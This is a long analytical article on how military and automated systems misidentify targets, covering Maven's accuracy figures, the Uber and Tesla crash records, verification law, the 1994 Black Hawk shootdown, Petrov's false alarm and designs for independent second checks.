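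US Africa Command acknowledges six civilian deaths in all its years of operations in Somalia, while Airwars estimates up to 170, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*. Airwars relies on local reports, so its figures can include people the military regards as fighters. The US count can leave out deaths that the military never investigated on the ground.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this but do not show that Maven increased harm, and Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed. Palantir, which took over much of the work after Google left the project in 2018, replied that its technology helps to protect civilians, but gave no figures. The article contains no reply from the Pentagon.

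One case in the study shows more directly how a detection can lead to an attack. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. A survivor told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim.

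If the survivor's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and someone then misjudged why it was there. Better object detection would not have prevented that mistake. An approaching vehicle looks threatening during a raid on a guarded compound, and the detection gave the commander something to act on but no evidence about the people in the vehicle.

### Where the 60% figure comes from

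Articles about Maven often report that it identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Military Times traces these figures to Pentagon data in a February 2024 Bloomberg report by Manson, which also gave a rate below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The report described how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven. The figures were at least two years old when the war with Iran began.

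Manson's 2026 book on Maven contains other figures, but they concern older software. Bot Mutiny relays that the first generation of models correctly detected less than 30% of objects in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Comparing these lower figures with the others by publication date could misleadingly suggest that Maven had become worse. None of these figures measures the version that Central Command used in 2026.

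A single accuracy figure also does not show which mistakes the software makes or how well hidden the objects were. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. The 60% figure is almost irrelevant to Minab, because the mistake there came from a database entry and not from software recognizing an object in an image.

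In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One that an experimental US Air Force system for finding missiles was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. It had been trained on images taken at a slant, then received images taken from almost directly overhead. A similar change also caused the radar classifiers in Shaya's tests to fail. A commander who believed the 90% figure would have put the odds of a correct label at 9 to 1 when they were about 1 to 3, an error by a factor of 27.

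### Uber's changing label

Accidents with automated cars leave fuller public records. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and LiDAR, and its computers stored each label they gave her. The US National Transportation Safety Board published the sequence of labels in its 2019 report.

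| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | other (from LiDAR, as are the labels below) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switched several times between vehicle and other | switched between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
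| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away. But whenever the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. With no earlier positions to use, it predicted that she would stay where she was. If she kept the label of vehicle or bicycle for a moment, the software predicted that she would follow her lane. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 5.6 metres in four seconds, more than the width of a lane. The full series of positions would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's path, regardless of the label.

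The software never labelled her a pedestrian because Uber's designers had not allowed for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. A fourth kind of sensor feeding the same software would not have corrected this mistaken assumption.

Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking so that false alarms would not make the car brake hard. The delay began 1.2 seconds before impact. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second and hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour (63 kilometres per hour). Uber had reduced the harm from false alarms without first making the labels stable, so the delay used up most of the time left before impact.

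The Volvo came with its own automatic braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that system on, varying Herzberg's movement in 20 ways. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The factory system was a better second channel than another sensor would have been, because its decisions did not depend on Uber's labels. However, Volvo was testing its own product and already knew how the crash had happened.

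The remaining safeguard was the operator behind the wheel, who had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. The safety board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticized Uber for inadequate risk assessment and for doing too little to keep its operators attentive. Uber later removed the braking delay and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. In a simulation of the crash, the new version recognized the pedestrian 88 metres away and started to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

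### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), relies on cameras and requires the driver to stay attentive. The company stopped fitting radar to new Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America in 2021. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in 2025 that radar and LiDAR reduce safety because their readings can conflict with the cameras' and the car's software must then choose between them.

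The fusion tests give this argument some support. In severe simulated fog, the BEVFusion detector did worse with its cameras than without them. But a car with only cameras cannot use disagreement with another kind of sensor as a warning, so it has to detect from the camera images alone that they have degraded.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can order recalls, is investigating this ability. It opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars in October 2024 after four crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars, in which it gathers the technical evidence for deciding whether to seek a recall.

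By then the agency had identified nine crashes. In those it reviewed, Tesla's software did not detect that visibility was poor, or did not warn the driver until just before the crash. The system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency was concerned that the problem persisted after Tesla updated the software that monitors the cameras. An engineering analysis does not establish that a defect exists.

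The investigation cannot yet show whether radar would have prevented the crashes. Radar could have detected many of the vehicles ahead despite the fog or glare, but the car's software would still have had to rely on its readings. It is also hard to estimate the failure rate from nine crashes without knowing how far Teslas drove in similar conditions. The agency noted that limits in Tesla's data could have led to an undercount.

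### From roads to weapons

The driving records are most useful for showing how a fault develops. Investigators could trace the Uber car's labels to a tenth of a second and find when the software discarded good evidence. A weapon system that reset a track's history after every new label could have the same fault. For example, if a Patriot radar tracked a jet from its entry into friendly airspace and the software then discarded all the data from before its descent, the remaining data would fit a missile better than the data from the whole flight did.

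Uber's remedy would only partly carry over to weapons. A car should avoid any solid object in its path, so better tracking could have saved Herzberg even with the wrong label. A weapon crew has to know whose object it is, which even a perfect record of its movement may not show. Caution is also riskier for the crew. Braking for a harmless object usually delays a car by a few seconds and carries some risk of a rear-end collision, while a crew that holds fire against a real missile may lose its ship.

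Crash rates are an even weaker guide. Albergotti compares AI in targeting with self-driving cars, which have some terrible accidents but, in his view, cause far fewer deaths overall than human drivers. Researchers can test such a claim for cars by comparing crashes per distance driven under similar conditions. No public record gives the equivalent figures for Maven, which would include the number of targets it helped select, how many turned out to be civilian, and the results for similar targets that people selected without it. Other road users also rarely try to fool a car's sensors, whereas Matviyuk's opponents use camouflage.

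The Minab strike resembles a navigation error more than it resembles either of these crashes. A driver with an old map may turn towards a road that no longer exists, but the driver or the car's sensors can still detect the barrier, and the car can stop. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge of the strike, thought the missiles had almost certainly flown to the coordinates they were given. If he is right, the last chance to notice the playground was before launch.

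## Verification requirements and how they have worked

Rules for checking a target before an attack usually require a certain level of effort or confidence, but few require evidence from a second, independent channel. Even a second check can fail. In 1994, two American fighter pilots checked two US Army helicopters electronically and by eye, but still misidentified them and shot them down.

### What the law and the rules of engagement require

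The main treaty rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. When it is unclear whether a normally civilian building, such as a school, is being used for military purposes, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is not.

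Several states, including the United Kingdom, have declared that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances. The duty to verify therefore requires more when more time and sensors are available. A commander attacking a fixed building may have to use an idle camera drone nearby, while a missile crew with 40 seconds to act may be unable to do any further checks. The article does not specify how many sensor channels must be used or how probable it must be that the identification is correct.

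More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law that binds every state. The US accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to instruct attackers to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

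Article 57 protects civilians, so it does not cover a friendly fighter. Its detailed duty to verify mainly concerns attacks that endanger civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, it requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses.

Protection against friendly fire comes mostly from rules of engagement, which often require positive identification. A card that US ground troops carried in the 2003 invasion of Iraq defined this as "a reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military one. Troops without that certainty had to ask the next higher commander. The card included no percentage or required number of sources.

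If "reasonable certainty" means at least 90%, a single radar report in the earlier worked example meets the standard when there are ten friends per enemy. With 4,000 friends per enemy, even two reports give only 71% if the channels share a tenth of their false alarms. A rule requiring only that two channels agree would still let the crew fire.

A confidence standard can be stricter than a two-channel rule if the crew knows the base rate and how far the channels' errors overlap. Crews seldom know either, which is a good practical reason for a rule that specifies the channels.

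In the 1991 air war over Iraq, American commanders generally required a pilot to have both no friendly IFF reply and a positive sign of an enemy type before firing at an aircraft beyond visual range. The Air Force's F-15C could often obtain both by itself, while Navy fighters usually had to wait for a radar aircraft to confirm. No coalition fighter shot down a friendly aircraft in that war. The rule probably helped, but Iraq also flew few sorties, and airborne radar could track many of its aircraft from take-off.

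For planned strikes, US doctrine separates vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target, from validation, in which the command checks that attacking it would be lawful and useful. Some reviews are optional, including the civilian-harm review that the Minab site did not get.

Vetting a target adds a second channel only if the analysts look beyond the record they are vetting. On 7 May 1999, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency but had marked the wrong location on a map. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that none of the military and intelligence databases used to check the target had the embassy's correct location. Consulting more of those databases would not have helped, but someone who had visited the embassy could have corrected them.

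### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue update

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) governs American weapons that automate part of an attack. Under its definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

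Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Realistic testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that they work as expected against an adversary who adapts. The operator's display must clearly show the system's status. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

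The directive does not require two sensors to agree, though a project's designer could choose to make agreement between a radar and a camera one of the weapon's limits.

| Rule | Standard | Second independent channel required? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | everything feasible | only where using one is feasible |
| positive identification, 2003 card | reasonable certainty | no |
| long-range air combat, 1991 | no friendly reply and a positive enemy indication | generally yes |
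| US target vetting | a review of the intelligence | no |
| Directive 3000.09 | human judgement and sufficient confidence from tests | no |

The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems that engage objects such as missiles to defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks. The automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis appear to fit this exemption, so air defence systems can avoid the extra review despite their long record of identification errors. They must still meet the general requirements for testing and displays.

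In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". If the phrase means that a person approves each target, the directive's text does not support this, because it sets out how the Pentagon may authorize weapons that do not need that approval.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on 5 June 2026, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year. In July, Just Security, a law and policy website, described the update as pending, and no new text appears to have become public by early December. The memorandum calls for reliable, controllable AI and rigorous testing, but it doesn't mention confirming a target through a second channel.

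Congress has not settled the matter either. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules that stress human judgement but urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). In July Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill containing the rules, in protest at the war with Iran. The bill had still not advanced when Congress adjourned at the end of September, according to *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* (War on the Rocks).

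### Two checks on two Black Hawks

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters that were flying low along a valley. All 26 people on board the helicopters died.

The pilots had started with IFF. The Black Hawks did not return the correct mode 1 code because their crews were still using the code for flights outside the zone and didn't know that aircraft inside it used another. In the encrypted mode 4, a friendly reply appeared on the lead pilot's display for about a second and then vanished. Later attempts got no reply, and investigators never fully explained why.

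The lead pilot then made a fast pass to look at the helicopters, wavered between two Soviet-made types that Iraq flew, the Hip and the Hind, and settled on the Hind. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks on stub wings, which looked somewhat like the Hind's weapon-carrying wings. The lead pilot asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman also flew past and called "Tally two", which meant only that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as agreement about the type. The wingman later told investigators that he had not positively identified the helicopters.

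Sight and radio are physically different channels, so a wrong transponder code cannot make a Black Hawk look like a Hind. But the pilots interpreted both checks believing that no friendly aircraft were in the zone, because fighters were supposed to sweep it before other allied aircraft entered. The failed IFF check therefore seemed natural to them, and they used the visual check only to decide which Iraqi helicopter they had found.

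A pilot who chooses only between Iraqi types will give a Black Hawk an Iraqi name every time. An Iraqi name is as likely for a friendly helicopter as for an enemy one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the second, visual check adds no evidence. A learned classifier fails in the same way when its list of classes lacks an object's true type. The visual check would have been more informative if the pilots had first considered what American helicopters with fuel tanks look like from above.

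Controllers on an airborne radar aircraft had much better evidence. They had spoken to the Black Hawks that morning and displayed them as friendly. When the fighters reported a contact, a controller first answered that there was nothing at that position and later confirmed a return. Nobody warned the fighter pilots that the contact might be friendly. The helicopter crews could not hear what was happening because they were using a different radio frequency.

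About eight minutes passed between the first radar contact and the first shot, and the two slow helicopters posed no immediate danger to the fighters. The pilots could have asked the controllers where every friendly helicopter was. Asking would have tested the belief behind both checks, whereas a closer look at the two aircraft would have tested it only if the pilots were prepared to recognize a Black Hawk.

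### Missile warnings and a second kind of sensor

The base rate is even more lopsided for warnings of nuclear attack, all of which have been false so far. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a warning centre south of Moscow when a satellite system indicated one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites were designed to detect the heat of rocket exhaust, and investigators blamed the error on sunlight reflected from high clouds.

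Petrov had no second sensor that could settle the question in time. Soviet ground radars could detect a missile only after it rose above their horizon, many minutes after launch. Until then, they would detect nothing whether or not there was an attack, so the lack of a detection was not evidence either way. Once any missiles would have risen above the horizon, the lack of a detection became strong evidence that none were coming.

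Petrov instead relied on what he knew of the system, which was new and which he distrusted, and on how he expected an attack to look. He thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. If, say, 1% of real attacks and half of all false alarms showed so few missiles at first, seeing only five would divide the odds of an attack by 50. This reasoning would have failed against an enemy who chose to begin with a small strike, and Petrov later admitted that he had not been certain. It is also unclear whether a different report would have led to war, since his superiors would also have had to judge the warning.

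American missile warning staff use a formal safeguard called "dual phenomenology". They try to confirm a warning with sensors that depend on different physical effects, usually satellites that detect heat and radars that detect echoes. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble a rocket's heat in satellite data, but it doesn't produce a missile echo on radar.

Data from each sensor also needs a separate route to the people who decide. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live computers of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, and screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. The agreement among the posts did not confirm the attack, because they all displayed the same data. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no attack, and dismissed the warning within about six minutes.

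An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves time to confirm a warning with a second sensor. The operator who shot down Flight 752 would have had less than a minute to act if the target had been a cruise missile. A crew in that position would need both sensors already pointed at the target, because it would have no time to call another site.

### USS Stark and Tower 22

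People can also die when a crew holds fire. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, and 37 sailors died. The crew knew the aircraft was Iraqi because an American radar aircraft had reported it. But Iraq was not fighting the United States, and its jets often flew past American ships on their way to attack shipping that served Iran.

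The jet turned towards Stark at about 21:05 and fired its first missile about two minutes later. The crew first challenged the jet by radio at about 21:08, when that missile was already in flight. The missile hit about a minute later. The ship's radars never detected the missiles, and the crew had not switched the close-range defensive gun to automatic.

The attack on the USS Stark is strong evidence that a history of harmless encounters can make a crew too slow, but weaker evidence against requiring verification. The rules of engagement allowed the ship to defend itself against a show of hostile intent, and the Navy's investigators blamed the captain and crew for failing to prepare. The crew could have challenged the jet sooner, turned the ship to give its weapons a clear field of fire and readied the decoys. None of those steps would have harmed an innocent aircraft, and each would have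 shortened the time between a later decision to fire and the shot.

On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia hit the living quarters at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 40 people. A day later, two unnamed officials said the defenders might have mistaken it for an American drone returning at the same time, according to *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024). The Hill's *Drone that killed US troops in Jordan likely evaded radars* then relayed an assessment that appeared to contradict this.

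The Army's later investigation does not support the officials' first report. According to Stars and Stripes (2025), troops in the operations centre were watching the American drone finish its flight at 5:30 a.m. A minute later, their screen showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The watch team and a powerful surveillance camera were still following the American drone as it landed. A low whirring sound followed at 5:35. On this account, the returning drone mattered because it held the crew's attention, whether or not anyone confused the two drones. Since the object appeared on the screen, the attacking drone probably did not escape detection altogether, though it may have evaded radar for most of its flight.

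The crew did not begin verification, so it did not cause the delay either. The outpost's second sensor channel, a camera, was pointed at an aircraft whose identity the crew already knew. An hour and a half earlier, a report had arrived that a militia-linked Telegram channel was discussing a drone attack. This warning could not identify the object, but it was a reason to point the camera at anything unknown.

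Correctly identifying the drone might not have stopped it. Ammon News' *Report reveals failures behind attack on U.S. base in Jordan* states that the outpost had only electronic defences against drones and that the Army had denied its request for an air defence system. But most of the 350 troops were asleep, and an alarm could have sent them to shelter. Iran Times' *Drone Attack That Killed 3 US Troops in Jordan* (2025) reports that the investigation found the attack was most likely preventable.

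Sounding an alarm requires much less certainty than firing a missile. If waking everyone for a false alarm is a thousandth as bad as leaving them asleep during an attack, the earlier formula for the firing threshold implies that the crew should sound the alarm once the probability of an attack reaches 0.1%. A rule that requires the same standard of proof for every response delays the alarm unnecessarily.

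### Designs for a useful second check

Missile warning practice shows that the strongest protection against a sensor fault or a misleading natural signal is a second sensor that works on a different physical principle. A second sensor does not protect against a shared false belief, as in the Black Hawk shootdown, or against matching a reading to the wrong track. A second observer should therefore describe the object before hearing its label, and the list of possible answers should include friendly types. But an observer who has heard the radio traffic will already know which answer is expected.

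A stated default tells the crew what to do when a channel fails. Air defence units can already set one through weapon control orders. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. "Weapons tight" limits them to targets identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" limits them to self-defence or a direct order. The battery that shot down the Tornado was operating under "weapons tight" although it lacked its full communications equipment, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. The article argues that isolated batteries need tighter rules.

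That advice is sound, but it would not have saved the Tornado by itself, because the crew fired in self-defence, which even "weapons hold" permits. The default would also have had to limit how crews acted on the software's missile label, for instance by requiring an isolated crew to confirm it with another source. An enemy can exploit such a default by jamming the link and then attacking. Commanders might accept that risk for a battery that others nearby can cover, but not for one that alone protects a crowded port.

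A visible indicator of sensor health would have helped Gettysburg's crew, who didn't know that their IFF was failing. Such an indicator has to test the whole path. According to The Cove, the IFF checks required of the Tornado's crew did not include an actual challenge and reply. The coalition added one almost immediately after the loss. A radar crew can similarly check that a known airliner appears in the right place, which would have exposed a bearing error of 107 degrees.

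The equivalent for databases is the age of each record. If 1% of military sites change to civilian use each year, a one-year-old label would be wrong about 1% of the time and a ten-year-old label about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Age is best measured from when somebody last examined fresh evidence about the site. The date of the last review can mislead, as it would have at Minab. Commanders reportedly bypassed age warnings before that strike. Blocking attacks on targets with old records until somebody supplies a recent image would therefore protect civilians better than displaying a warning, though it would also delay some valid attacks.

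When friendly aircraft return along a safe corridor, an aircraft's position helps show whether it is friendly. If 95% of returning friendly aircraft use the corridor and 5% of enemy missiles fly along it, finding an object there multiplies the odds that it is friendly by 19. If the enemy learns the route and sends half its missiles that way, the factor drops to about 2. Planners therefore have to change corridors regularly and tell every battery about each change. The Cove recommends showing such routes on the crew's display. It adds that a second Tornado, flying with the one that was lost, had a working IFF, which a shared air picture could have shown.

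Letting people other than the shooter stop an engagement makes use of evidence that arrives late or that the shooter doesn't have. On Gettysburg and on the radar aircraft over Iraq, such people had information that pointed to friendly aircraft. They could act on it if anyone were allowed to call a stop, using a clear phrase on a channel the shooter always hears. But each additional person with a veto makes it easier to miss an enemy. If five people would each wrongly stop 2% of justified shots, and their mistakes are independent, together they will stop nearly 10%. Those mistakes matter little when the target is a building that can be attacked the next day, but they could be disastrous when it is a missile a minute away.

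### Speed and verification in 2026

Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The pace of strikes in the war with Iran supports the concern. At least 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. One person approving all of them in that time would have had at most 86 seconds for each. Ten people working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes per target, enough to compare a record with a recent image but not to research a doubtful site. Commanders can spread the work over the weeks before a war, but the records then have more time to go out of date.

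The Pentagon responds that people remain responsible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions", according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). Lyngaas adds that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in the process. Both statements can be true even when a person approves a label without any independent evidence, so they do not answer the witnesses' objection.

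Other officials and analysts worry more about delay. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September in which he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. The memo speeds up equipment approval but leaves the rules for using the equipment unchanged. An outpost like Tower 22 could benefit from getting suitable defences sooner, without its crew having to accept weaker evidence before firing.

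*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington-based Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes a broader case for speed. A single small attack drone in Ukraine can require three to six people, and most drones become useless if jamming cuts the link to their operators. The paper argues that armies that insist on a person at every step will lose to those that do not, and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia is learning from autonomous systems in combat. But it states in one place that nobody has fielded full autonomy on the drone itself and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. It gives no misidentification rates for either side, so its evidence is more about the pace of fighting than the accuracy of targeting.

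CSIS also wants Directive 3000.09 to cover targeting software as well as the weapons it directs. Its proposed definition covers software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would exclude a system like Maven as long as a person approves each strike. Elsewhere, the paper proposes covering any AI agent whose actions can lead to destruction. That broader definition would require review of the software's data and testing even where a person makes the final decision.

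Automation can speed up checking as well as targeting, which is the best argument for more automation. In the earlier example, a full manual check of 1,000 fixed sites took 167 hours and found eight of the ten that had become civilian. Suppose software first compares every record with a recent image, flags seven of the ten changed sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Analysts then have 57 sites to examine, which takes nine and a half hours at ten minutes each. If they again recognize 80% of the changed sites they examine, between four and five remain on the list, compared with two after the full manual check and ten with no check.

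The full manual check is better when analysts have enough time for it. When they don't, the automated screen prevents more than half the mistakes with about 6% of the work, and the analysts can spend any remaining time on the sites it did not flag. The benefit depends on the software using new images. If it only checks the old record for consistency, it will pass all ten changed sites.

Somebody also has to keep measuring how much such software misses, because its accuracy can change with the terrain, the season and the enemy's methods. Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring plan before an autonomous weapon subject to senior review enters service. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey in which the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, questioned officials on ten military AI projects,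 some at an early stage. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The office that helps teach Pentagon staff the department's guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February.
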